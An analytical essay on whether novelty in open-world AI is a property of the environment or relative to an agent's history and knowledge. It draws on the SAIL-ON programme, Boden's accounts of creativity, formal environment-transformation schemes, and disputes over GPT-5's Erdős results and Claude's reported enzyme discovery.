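# Is novelty in the world or relative to what an agent knows?

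## The dispute over whether novelty lies in the world

Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word *novelty* for unforeseen things that a system may meet while it works, such as a new kind of object, a rule that has stopped holding, or a person who behaves unlike anyone the system has dealt with. They study novelty because systems that do well under their training conditions often fail when those conditions change. They call a setting a closed world if the designers know everything relevant beforehand, and an open world if the unforeseen can happen. Researchers largely agree that a good system in an open world would notice what is new and cope with it. They disagree considerably about what makes something new, and in particular about whether a thing can be novel in itself or only novel to somebody.

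Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, give the example of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies the substances in a sample. It is familiar to a doctor who uses it to measure a diabetic patient's metabolites, but novel to the patient, who has never come across one and cannot work out what it does from anything he knows. The machine is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the two people. Goel and colleagues conclude that novelty is a relation between some aspect of an environment and an agent's cognitive system. They contrast this with the view that novelty is a property of objects, which they attribute to Boult et al. (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*. That may be a little unfair, since Boult et al. write about inputs that are unknown *to a learning system*.

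The example is a good argument that "novel for" needs somebody to complete it, but it doesn't rule out another sense of "novel". When a hospital installs its first mass spectrometer, the hospital changes for everyone in it, including a doctor who used such a machine for years elsewhere.

In this literature, an *agent* is a system that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. It may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Goel and colleagues' definition also includes a store of knowledge and a way to draw inferences from it. The *environment* is the set of states the surroundings can be in and the way one state leads to another. It contains inert objects and often other agents. A *task* is a starting situation plus a goal. Goel and colleagues test their agent in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, where the environment contains trees, a crafting table, traders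 and a rival, and the task is to make a pogo stick.

### The SAIL-ON programme and its two definitions

Much of the dispute arose within one research programme, the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in February 2019. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the programme manager, Ted Senator, illustrated the aim by asking whether a chess program could figure out what had changed and adapt if, in the middle of a game, the board grew, rooks began to move like bishops, or the object became to capture all the opponent's pawns. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), an editorial that Senator co-wrote, the programme ran from 2019 to 2023, with ten teams building agents and six building tests for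 them in domains such as Monopoly, Angry Birds and image recognition. With limited time and experience, the agents had to *detect* novelty, *characterise* it (work out what kind it was) and *accommodate* it (change their own behaviour until they performed acceptably again).

Researchers who took part in SAIL-ON, or built on its work, define novelty in different ways. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a test of physical reasoning based on Angry Birds, reports that SAIL-ON counts situations as novel if they "violate implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world". *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) also credits SAIL-ON for its definition, but describes it as "a sudden, unannounced, and persistent change" to the things in an environment. The change may affect what kinds of thing there are, what properties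 and goals they have, or how they act, behave and interact.

These definitions differ in whether novelty requires an agent. If novelty is the violation of an agent's assumptions, it can't exist without one. The smart home definition would apply even to a house with no software, though "unannounced" does suggest someone who might have received an announcement.

DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, the March 2019 call for proposals that founded the programme, defines novelty by violated assumptions in three slightly different ways. One passage refers to assumptions about agents, the environment and their interactions, and leaves open whose they are. Another places the assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. A third refers to assumptions about "the world", by which it means a specified domain such as chess or a visual classifier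 for cars. The smart home wording probably came from a different product of the programme, a catalogue of types of novelty that test builders could introduce. Its final version lists new classes, attributes or representations of things ranging from objects, agents and actions to goals and events, which is close to the list that Holder and Eaves use.

Even in 2019, DARPA did not consistently treat novelty as relative to the agent. Senator said at the launch that an AI system must first "recognize the world has changed", and the call for proposals lists correctly identifying that *a change occurred* among the things to score. An agent whose assumptions still held after a change would then have a change to identify but, by the call's own definition, no novelty.

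By 2025, Holder, Langley and colleagues were writing in their editorial about conditions that violate the designer's assumptions, rather than the agent's, or that fall outside the training data. The two sets of assumptions can differ. For example, a chess program may contain no statement that the board will stay the same size, but have room for only 64 squares. A person would find that assumption by inspecting the design.

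### Three positions

Behind these wordings stand three views of what novelty is.

On one view, novelty is a change in the environment. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, treat it as the difference between an original environment and a transformed version, whether or not any agent has met either. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, likewise write of a novelty "introduced in the environment", which an agent then has to detect. Langley (2020), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, earlier proposed a framework for describing environments and how they can change over time. The main attraction of this view is that a tester can compare agents by presenting the same change to each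 of them. Molineaux and colleagues object that under agent-relative definitions, two agents would face the "same" novelty only if their earlier experiences were identical.

On another view, novelty is difference from an agent's history. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, define it as any element of the environment that was absent from the agent's training environments. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, formalize the idea with functions that measure how dissimilar two states are. To apply such a definition, a tester needs a record of what the agent has encountered but does not need to know how the agent interpreted it.

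On the remaining view, novelty is a gap in an agent's knowledge. In *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) define something as novel to an agent if the agent can neither recall it nor derive it from what it knows. Goel and colleagues, several of whom are in the same Tufts University group, adopt this definition. It implies that something an agent has never encountered may not be novel to it, because the agent could have worked it out, and that something may become novel again if the agent forgets it.

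The history view and the knowledge view are close enough that Goel and colleagues blur them. In their mass spectrometer example, the machine is novel to a patient who has not encountered it *or* cannot derive any knowledge about it. In the definition that follows, a thing is novel to an agent who has not experienced it *and* cannot derive it. The machine would therefore be novel to someone who had read the manual but never seen it under the example's wording, but not under the definition's.

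Some cases from chess separate the three views:

| Case | Has the environment changed? | Is it unlike what the agent has met? | Is it beyond what the agent can recall or infer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks start to move like bishops; the agent has only ever played ordinary chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rooks start to move like bishops; the agent has trained on that variant and remembers it | Yes | No | No |
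| In an ordinary game, an agent that knows all the rules first sees five queens on the board | No | Yes | No |
| In an ordinary game, the opponent makes a legal but rare type of capture that the agent has never seen or learned about | No | Yes | Yes |
| The opponent makes the same capture; the agent met it once and has forgotten it | No | No | Yes |

The "Yes" for the five queens depends on how small a difference counts, and a coarser comparison would group the position with other late-game positions.

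Eric Kildebeck, of the University of Texas at Dallas, is an author of the environment-based framework of Molineaux and colleagues, the history-based definition of Doctor and colleagues, and the agent-relative paper on the mass spectrometer, so the three views do not belong to separate camps. Doctor and colleagues also repeat DARPA's wording about assumptions a page or so after giving their own definition. This overlap suggests that people often pick the definition that suits their current task.

 

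(Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled: it should read "Such borrowing suggests that people often pick the definition that suits the job at hand.")

Molineaux and colleagues grant that agent-relative frameworks are useful for judging how prepared an agent is for new challenges, and they attribute the two uses of "novelty" to history and language. To that extent the dispute is verbal, but it becomes substantive when someone has to run a test. The agent in the second row of the table will cope with the changed rooks at once, and the tester must decide whether it has handled a novelty or played a game it already knew.

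The views also differ on whether the speed of a change matters. Holder, Eaves and colleagues separate novelty from anomalies, which are isolated outliers, and from concept drift, a change in the data that typically happens gradually. Goel (2024), in *Towards building Autonomous AI Agents and Robots for Open World Environments*, also distinguishes novelty from concept drift, but because he sees novelty as a relation to an agent. His example is a space telescope, which is new to a layman and routine for an astronomer. A change that happened gradually over a year would not count as novelty on the smart home definition, whereas on Goel's the pace does not matter in itself, only whether the agent has experienced the thing or can form a representation of it.

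### Relative does not mean subjective

Muhammad and colleagues write that novelty is "in the eye of the beholder", but their definition does not make it a matter of opinion. Whether an agent has met something is a fact, and so is whether it remembers the meeting. Novelty is relative in the way that being a stranger is relative. A stranger is always a stranger to someone, but whether two people have met does not depend on what either of them believes. Similarly, a mass spectrometer is new to a patient who has never met one, even if he mistakes it for a printer and walks past.

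In their formal framework, Muhammad and colleagues count an agent's states, including its computational states, among the states of the environment. The contents of a program's memory are then facts about the world, just as the position of a rook on a chessboard is. The dispute is therefore over which facts a claim of novelty depends on.

Testers can use a log of training games to check what a chess program has encountered. It is much harder to establish what the program could infer, because that depends on how long it may reason, and because a neural network's knowledge is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read off as a list of statements. Testers therefore have a practical reason to prefer definitions based on change or history, whatever they think of the knowledge view in principle.

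Muhammad and colleagues point out that machine learning tests typically ask an agent to detect what its *designers* consider novel, namely items missing from the training data. The reasoning is that any agent familiar with that data should notice such items, but whether it can depends partly on how finely it discriminates.

### The parts of a novelty claim

A claim that something is novel combines several claims, and one of the smart home tests helps separate them. Holder, Eaves and colleagues feed software 200 days of sensor readings from a real home, and the software has to infer what the resident is doing, such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine. At a random point between day 30 and day 50, the testers alter the data. In one version, visitors appear in the home.

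Calling the visitors novel means comparing them with an earlier record, which might be the software's training data, the days before the visitors came, or everything that has ever happened in the house. If the resident had guests during the training period, whether the visitors count as novel depends on which record is used. Calling them novel also implies that something changed. Here the change is the visitors' arrival, an event in the house that would have happened even with the sensors switched off.

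*What the agent can perceive* also matters. The software receives readings from motion detectors, door sensors, and light and temperature sensors, so a visitor who sat still would leave little trace. Readings can also change when nothing meaningful in the world has changed. Doctor and colleagues describe a planning system for an underwater vehicle whose developers had assumed, in simulation, that every change in perception meant a meaningful change in the world. In the real sea, many different readings correspond to effectively one state, so such a system tends to report discrepancies endlessly and may get stuck replanning.

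Someone must also choose a measure of difference and decide how large a difference counts as novel. No two days in a house produce identical readings, so without a threshold every day would count as novel. Boult and colleagues therefore require a theory of novelty to specify dissimilarity functions with thresholds, as well as the world, the observations available to the agent and the agent's internal state.

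The agent's *knowledge and expectations* come last. The software has a model of normal days in this home, and the visitors' movements are unlikely under that model. Expectation and change often go together, and some definitions combine them. For example, the abstract of *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* has the phrase "structurally unexpected environmental changes", which contains two conditions. A change the agent already expected would meet only one of them, as would an ordinary event that surprised the agent.

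## New to one person and new to history

To call something new is to compare it with an earlier record, which can belong to one person, to a group, or to everyone who has ever lived. Writers on creativity discussed this well before AI researchers argued about it. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden distinguished two senses in which an idea can be new. Boden, who worked on psychology and AI at the University of Sussex, wanted to explain how a mind produces an idea it has never had.

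### Boden's two senses of "new"

Boden (2004) writes in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that a creative idea is new, surprising and valuable. An idea is *P-creative* (P for psychological) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who comes up with it, however many others have had it before. It is *H-creative* (H for historical) if, in addition, nobody else has ever had it. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first. Boden thinks this takes nothing away from the girl, and that we would if anything admire her more for matching Shakespeare.

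In a later paper, *Computer models of creativity*, Boden also applies the terms "psychological" and "historical" to novelty itself.

Boden calls H-creativity a special case of P-creativity. If no human being has had an idea before, the person now having it has not had it before either. The same reasoning applies to any nested sets of past ideas. Let P be the set of ideas that one scientist has had so far, G the set that members of her research group have had, and H the set that any human being has had. She belongs to the group and the group belongs to humanity, so P ⊆ G ⊆ H. An idea missing from H must also be missing from G and P, but an idea missing from P may well be in H.

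This only works if the sets contain everything that people have thought. The published literature doesn't, because people have ideas they never publish. A scientist who publishes a result she reached four years ago adds something new to the literature that is not new to her.

Boden grants that historians of art and science care mostly about H-creativity, but *Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994), a summary of her book, gives two reasons why a psychologist should care more about P-creativity. First, whether an idea is H-creative depends on things outside the thinker's head. Suppose two chemists reach the same idea by the same steps, one of them a month after the other. Only the earlier one is H-creative, but there is no difference in their thinking for a theory of how minds work to explain. Historians' beliefs about who was first also depend on accidents that affect whether evidence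 of an idea survives, and Boden mentions floods, fashions, illnesses, rivalries and wars. Boden concludes that there can be no psychological theory of H-creativity as such. Second, a theory of P-creativity would also cover H-creative ideas, because every H-creative idea is P-creative.

### Ideas that could not have occurred before

Some ideas are new only because nobody happened to have them earlier. Boden's example is an odd sentence about deckchairs on a mountain and some artificial flowers. Probably no one had produced it before she did, but any competent English speaker could have, since ordinary English grammar allows it. She contrasts such first-time novelties with ideas that *could not* have arisen unless somebody changed the thinker's existing rules.

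She uses the term *conceptual space* for a style of thinking together with the principles that determine what is possible in it. Her fullest example is Western music. For centuries composers wrote pieces that started and finished in a home key, and over time they departed from it more often and more daringly. Those departures explored possibilities that the system had contained from the start. Arnold Schoenberg gave up the home key, and the atonal music that resulted lay outside the system.

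Two of the chess cases from the previous section differ in the same way. Five queens on a board is rare, but the ordinary rules permit it, rather like the deckchair sentence. No sequence of legal moves leads to a game in which rooks move like bishops.

"Could not" is also relative to something. Boden accepts that calling an idea radically creative means referring, openly or tacitly, to a particular set of rules. An idea can therefore be new relative to a record of past ideas or to a set of rules, and neither kind of novelty implies the other. The deckchair sentence is in nobody's record but falls within the rules of English. A traveller who has memorised a phrase in a language she doesn't speak has the phrase in her record but no rules that would produce it.

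Boden also separates whether a set of rules could describe a structure from how somebody actually produced it. This matters because rules may allow far more than anyone will ever reach. She notes that people have long since made every possible move in noughts and crosses, while the possibilities in chess are finite but astronomically many. We can therefore infer little about whether a chess player would ever have reached a position from the fact that the rules allow it.

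She seems to have loosened this condition over time. In 1994 she held that producing a new sentence is not, in general, P-creative. By 2004 she reserved "could not" for the deepest cases, and she counted people as creative if they explored a familiar style and found an unsuspected possibility in it. She compares this to turning off the motorway and finding a village that was on the road map all along.

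### Objections to the account

Philosophers have criticised both the rules and the phrase "new to the person". David Novitz denied that radical creativity has to transform a conceptual space, and explained it by the recombination of ideas. Boden also counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as creative, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. But she holds that combination theories don't explain how people come to connect the ideas, and that they leave out ideas that seem to have been impossible beforehand.

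It is also hard to say what counts as one of a thinker's rules. Suppose a composer follows the rules of tonal harmony and also has a habit of dropping one rule at a time to hear what happens. Atonal music is impossible under the rules of harmony alone, but if the habit counts as one of her rules, it was possible all along. If we include enough in a thinker's rules, nearly any transformation becomes exploration. Boden can answer that she always meant "impossible relative to a stated set of rules". That seems right, but then whether an idea could have occurred to someone depends on which of her rules we decide to count.

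Maria Kronfeldner worries about copying. A pupil who reads a theorem in a textbook acquires an idea that is new to her but has created nothing. Kronfeldner therefore also requires originality, meaning that the thinker did not simply take the idea from somebody else. Boden's wording, that the person "comes up with" the idea, already excludes the pupil. Boden also accepts that we might hesitate to call the twelve-year-old's remark creative if an adult had been talking around the subject with her, encouraging her to speak figuratively and mentioning one or more of the key ideas.

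Other critics dispute what creativity requires besides newness. Berys Gaut requires that the idea be produced with flair, which rules out lucky accidents and mechanical searches. Dustin Stokes describes a minimal kind of creative thought, which need only be new to the thinker's own mind and come about through the thinker's agency instead of by accident. These proposals concern how an idea came about and don't change what it is compared with to decide whether it is new. An idea may therefore be new and still earn no credit for the person who had it.

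### Whether historical novelty belongs to the world

H-creativity seems to be a kind of novelty that lies in the world. If one person had an idea before everyone else, she had it first whatever anybody believes. Boden's remark that we are often mistaken about H-creativity supports this reading, since we can only be mistaken about something that does not depend on our opinion. Her 2004 definition does include the words "so far as we know". If those words were part of what makes an idea H-creative, it would stop being H-creative on the day a historian found that someone had it earlier. It is more natural to read them as a warning about how confident we can be.

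Historical novelty is objective, but it is relative to a record (humanity's) and a date. Someone who has the identical idea a week later does nothing H-creative. Using humanity's record is a choice. If the inhabitants of some other planet had proved Euclid's theorems a million years before he did, his proofs would still count as H-creative by Boden's definition. People overlook this relativity because they share the same record, much as people in one town can say it is noon without mentioning a time zone.

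We could count as new only what has never happened anywhere. This sense of novelty doesn't depend on choosing a person or group, and I see no harm in calling it a property of the world's history, though it is still a relation to everything that came earlier. It has little practical use because nobody can check it. When people announce that a result is new, they have usually compared it with a much smaller record, such as a curated list or the papers they know of. Two recent disputes arose because the audience took a claim about a small record as a claim about all of history.

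### The "open" Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which introduces a test that uses these problems to evaluate AI systems, gives a total of 1,217, with 652 unsolved.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom objected at once. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he called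 Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers he had not known about. Weil deleted the post.

On Bloom's site, "open" meant that Bloom knew of no solution. Sellke's wording was accurate. Weil's was false, because he took "open" to mean that nobody had found one. He could have learned otherwise from the site's history. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

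Keeping such a list up to date with the literature is also hard. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out which version made the most sense. An old paper may well settle that version in different terms without mentioning Erdős, and then someone has to recognise that it solves the same problem.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote of the episode that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". That seems unfair to the model and to Sellke, since it was Weil who claimed the solutions were new. Finding ten solutions that the keeper of the list had missed is useful, but it is literature search. In Boden's terms, it gives no evidence of H-creativity in mathematics. It gives little evidence of P-creativity either, because a system that looks up a proof has not come up with it.

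### The enzyme system in the viruses

The second dispute is harder to settle. On 23 September, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in viruses that infect bacteria. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search. About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents for 21 hours, gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template). They selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. One report described a reverse transcriptase gene with a partner gene beside it and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic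 named the system ART, and nobody yet knows what it does.

Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic said only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also acknowledged that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

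Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group already knew of the system. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says that the group identified and characterised the same sequences in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons". He also rejects the comparison with CRISPR. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. The group had not published the work in a journal or as a preprint.

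Mestre offers two explanations. Information from his work may have reached the model through training, though he says he has no proof of this. He thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists brought far more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. This gives the second explanation some indirect support because the team had the expertise to steer the search, but it doesn't show that they did so.

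Anthropic says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, citing the New York Times, reports the company's reply to the suspicion about training. Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

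Much of what the two sides say is compatible. Anthropic's reply about publications concerns the published literature, and Mestre agrees that his group had published nothing. His claim is about what his group knew. If the two findings are the same, ART was new to the literature in September 2026 but not new to humanity. The discovery was then not H-creative, because Boden's definition depends on whether anyone has had the idea before, not on whether anyone has published it. Scientists often award credit by publication, which is a reasonable way to settle priority but a different test from Boden's. As Recul points out, nobody outside can yet compare the two bodies of evidence, so it remains uncertain whether the findings are the same.

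The remaining disagreement is about what was new to Claude. If Mestre's drafts had entered the training data, the idea might not have been new to the model. If the scientists steered the search towards a system they already had in mind, the case would resemble Boden's adult who drops the key ideas into a conversation with the twelve-year-old. The pattern might then be new to Claude, but calling the discovery autonomous would be misleading. Anthropic denies that either happened. A full log of the prompts and data the agents received would help show whether the scientists steered the search. Whether the drafts were in the training data is harder to establish, because that would also require inspecting the data.

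### From ideas to situations

The repeats were in the viruses' DNA before anyone noticed them, and the dispute is over who first had an idea about them. Researchers who test AI systems mostly study a different kind of novelty, that of the situations an agent meets, and only some of Boden's account applies to it.

Her reason for putting the individual first carries over well. If a robot has never encountered a wet floor, the fact that millions of people have doesn't help it, unless some of their experience reached it through its training or design. Explaining how the robot copes requires knowing its own history, which is why testers may keep an experience record, a list held outside the agent of the states it has encountered. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, similarly distinguishes what is new to a system from what is new to its developer.

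A machine's experience is not always part of humanity's. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself has met positions that no human has ever seen, so a position could be new to human play but familiar to the program. For artificial agents, "new to history" implies "new to the agent" only if history includes what machines have met.

Other parts of Boden's account of creativity do not apply to novel situations. Boden requires a creative idea to be valuable, but a flood in a warehouse is a novel situation for a robot whether or not any good comes of it. Originality does not apply either, since the robot did not create the flood and earns no credit for encountering it. Copying makes an idea less creative, but it helps an agent face new situations. A robot that has learned from another robot's experience of floods may be well prepared for one, and on a knowledge-based definition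 the flood may not be novel to it.

An idea also has to occur to somebody, so there is always at least one agent it could be new to, whereas a situation can arise with no agent present.

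## Changes to the environment described without an agent

If a situation can arise with no agent present, it should be possible to say how it differs from an earlier one without mentioning an agent. In the chess variant where rooks move like bishops, for example, anyone can compare the altered rules with the ordinary ones and list the differences. The list is the same whether or not anyone has played either game. This is the strongest case for locating novelty in the world, because complete descriptions of two environments determine the difference between them, regardless of any player's training or memory.

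On the environment-based view of Molineaux and colleagues, a change remains novel however long the agent has experienced it. The altered rooks differ from ordinary ones as much in the thousandth game as in the first. Under definitions based on an agent's history, the change stops being novel once the agent has experienced it for a while.

The argument depends on a way of describing environments completely enough to compare them. Langley outlined one in 2020, and Molineaux and colleagues later formalized it.

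### Langley's four elements

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley imagines an underwater vehicle, built for coastal waters, that enters a region with strong currents, kelp that fouls its propellers and a volcanic vent whose chemistry damages its batteries. He argues that a theory of such changes needs a way to characterise possible environments, and suggests four elements for doing so. Each element has a matching kind of *transformation*, a specified change that turns one environment into another.

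| Element | What it covers | Examples of a transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Spatio-temporal setting | The space itself, and quantities that vary across it, such as salinity | Water currents reverse; a flat world becomes a sphere |
| Structures | Objects, their categories and attributes, and the perceptions and beliefs of agents | A new species appears; an agent changes its belief about who is an ally |
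| Processes | Physical change, the effects of agents' actions, and the way objects give rise to perceptions | Hail storms begin; agents become able to jump; a blind spot develops |
| Constraints | Natural laws, and the goals and social norms of agents | A reaction needs a higher temperature; the rules of a race change |

Langley's description of the environment includes the beliefs and goals of the other inhabitants and the processes that give the vehicle its own perceptions. He keeps only the world model of the agent under study separate, and that model may use an entirely different notation. Describing a change "without an agent" therefore means describing it without reference to what that agent knows or expects. Langley offers no formalism, though he says that a full theory would include one.

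### A formal scheme

Molineaux and colleagues describe environments in a notation called the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language (T-SAL), which they adapt from the languages that automated planning researchers use to state problems. A T-SAL environment has two parts. The *domain* lists the types of object, the quantities that can vary, and the actions, events and processes that change them. The *scenario generator* produces starting situations, usually with some randomness, and specifies how to score each agent's performance. For chess, the domain would contain the rules for moving pieces, and the scenario generator would contain the starting position and the scoring.

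A change to the domain is an *R-transformation*, and a change to the scenario generator is a *T-transformation*. The letters come from Wiggins, who formalized Boden's account of creativity and used R for the rules that determine what a space contains and T for the rules for moving through it. In chess, making rooks move like bishops is an R-transformation, while starting every game with five queens on the board is a T-transformation because the pieces move as before.

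Molineaux and colleagues define 30 R-transformations. Some change which states are possible, for instance by adding a type of object. Others change what agents can do, which instantaneous events occur, or which continuous processes run. T-transformations replace part of the scenario generator, for example so that blocks start at twice their usual speed.

A transformation *t* takes an environment, consisting of a domain *d* and a scenario generator *g*, and returns another, so that apply(*t*, *d*, *g*) = (*d*′, *g*′). In a sequence of transformations, each is applied to the result of the one before. The formula has no term for what an agent knows.

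Their running example is Cart-Pole, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Originally an agent can push any cart it controls, and each push adds to the cart's velocity. One transformed version limits how much pushing an agent can do, in four steps:

1. Add a new quantity, the push budget, with a value for each agent.
2. Add a precondition to the push action: the agent's remaining budget must be greater than the force of the push.
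3. Add an effect to the push action: the budget falls by the force of the push.
4. Add a generator that gives every agent a budget of 100 at the start.

Steps 1 to 3 are R-transformations and step 4 is a T-transformation. If each push has a force of 1, an agent can push 99 times. Its budget is then 1, and another push would require more than 1. An agent that pushes every 0.02 seconds, as in the common version of the problem, would have to stop after just under two seconds. A tester can work this out before choosing an agent to test, and another laboratory could reproduce the change exactly.

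Molineaux and colleagues also write formal tests for the eight kinds of change that SAIL-ON's researchers distinguished: changes to objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. A sequence passes the test for actions if one of its steps adds or removes a precondition or effect of an action that existed just before that step, and the action is still in the domain after the whole sequence has been applied. The agent under test must also be of a type that cannot perform the action, because SAIL-ON reserved this category for the behaviour of other agents.

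The push budget passes the earlier checks, since steps 2 and 3 alter an action that already existed. It seems to fail the last one, because the agent under test can push and has a budget like any other agent. Molineaux and colleagues nevertheless list the push budget as a change to actions. The inconsistency is minor, but it is interesting because they could state the transformation without singling out the agent under test, and needed to mention that agent only to categorize it.

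### The choice of description and of starting point

Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge that the category can also depend on how someone describes the environment. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, analyses a version of Cart-Pole in which the agent pushes left or right at every step with a force of 10. Suppose a steady wind now pushes the cart to the right with a force of 2. A modeller could add the wind as a new process, or leave it out and change the push action so that pushes to the right have a force of 12 and pushes to the left a force of 8. The first description changes a natural process and the second changes what agents can do, but the cart moves identically under both. The modeller therefore partly chooses the kind of change, but not whether something changed, since the cart moves differently from before under either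 description.

The choice of starting environment is a more serious difficulty, because every transformation changes some earlier environment. *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty* (Clary, 2023) also favors transformations, and studies novelties that replace a value or set in a causal model of the "non-novel world". This leaves open what makes that world non-novel. In principle, enough additions and removals could turn chess into Cart-Pole, so almost any environment is a transformed version of any other. Calling an environment novel is therefore not very informative unless we specify which environment it is being compared with.

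Someone who thinks novelty is in the world can reply that distance also depends on a reference point, which a surveyor can pick without asking what anyone knows. A tester can likewise stipulate the original environment. That seems right, but testers generally start from the environment in which the agents trained or for which they were designed. For a chess program that had only ever played with rooks that move like bishops, ordinary chess would be the sensible test. The two games differ regardless of what any agent knows, but the reason for calling one of them the original usually lies in some agent's history.

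Langley's own examples illustrate this. The vent and the kelp were presumably there before the vehicle arrived, so only the vehicle's position has changed. In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022), an airborne spider's web tangles the rotor of a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest, where spiders' webs are not new. One can still describe each case as a change to the agent's surroundings, but those surroundings then depend on where the agent is.

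Langley is also interested only in transformations that make an agent's initial expertise inadequate. He defines open-world learning as a problem in which sudden, unannounced changes degrade an agent's performance, and he notes that changing the colour of a landscape may not affect an agent that collects objects. The change of colour is still a transformation, but whether it makes the agent's expertise inadequate depends on what that expertise is. An agent that finds rocks by their contrast with the sand might fail at once. Langley describes changes without reference to the agent's knowledge, but he needs that knowledge to say which changes matter.

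Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, in *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation*, try to make the selection without consulting the agent's knowledge. Molineaux is one of the four authors. Their program generates transformations at random, and they want to keep those from which an agent could learn something. They set three conditions, each stated in terms of a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions:

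- *Relevance*: some policy has a different expected performance in the two environments.
- *Noticeability*: some policy almost always leads to observations in the new environment that it would almost never have led to in the old one.
- *Controllability*: some policy does better in the new environment than the policy that was best in the old one.

Each condition concerns some policy the agent could follow, whether or not it does. The conditions therefore depend on the agent's sensors and available actions but not on what it has learned. This also makes them weak, because the recoloured landscape counts as relevant if at least one possible policy would do worse on it, even if no agent in the test uses such a policy.

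Their experiments tested only relevance, using a narrower test than the definition. A planning program made one plan from the modified description of the environment and another from the original description, and the researchers ran both plans in the modified environment. They counted the transformation as relevant if the plans' costs differed on any of ten problems. The plan based on the original description is in effect that of an agent that doesn't know about the change, so the test reintroduces a comparison between knowing and not knowing.

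### Whether a list of changes is a closed world

Boult and colleagues argue that any theory that works by generating novelties, such as Langley's, "must be incomplete", because a collection of defined worlds and any enumerable set of transformations between them form, by definition, a closed world. Any list of changes a tester writes down may leave out something that happens.

They propose instead a theory that supplies only a test for novelty. They compare it to defining a circle by the equation *x*² + *y*² = 1, which lets one check whether any given point lies on the circle without having a procedure for drawing it. Their functions are likewise supposed to settle whether a situation is novel when it turns up, even if nobody foresaw it.

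Dannenhauer and colleagues estimate that a single transformation of one planning problem, Data Network, yields at least 1,570,323 new environments, and they argue that a space too large for anyone to enumerate will contain novelty. I doubt that size answers the objection, because even an infinite set can leave things out, as the even numbers leave out 3. Molineaux and colleagues give an example of a change missing from their own scheme. T-SAL cannot describe what an agent is able to observe, so it cannot express a robot losing its GPS signal. Langley's list has room for that change because it includes perceptual processes.

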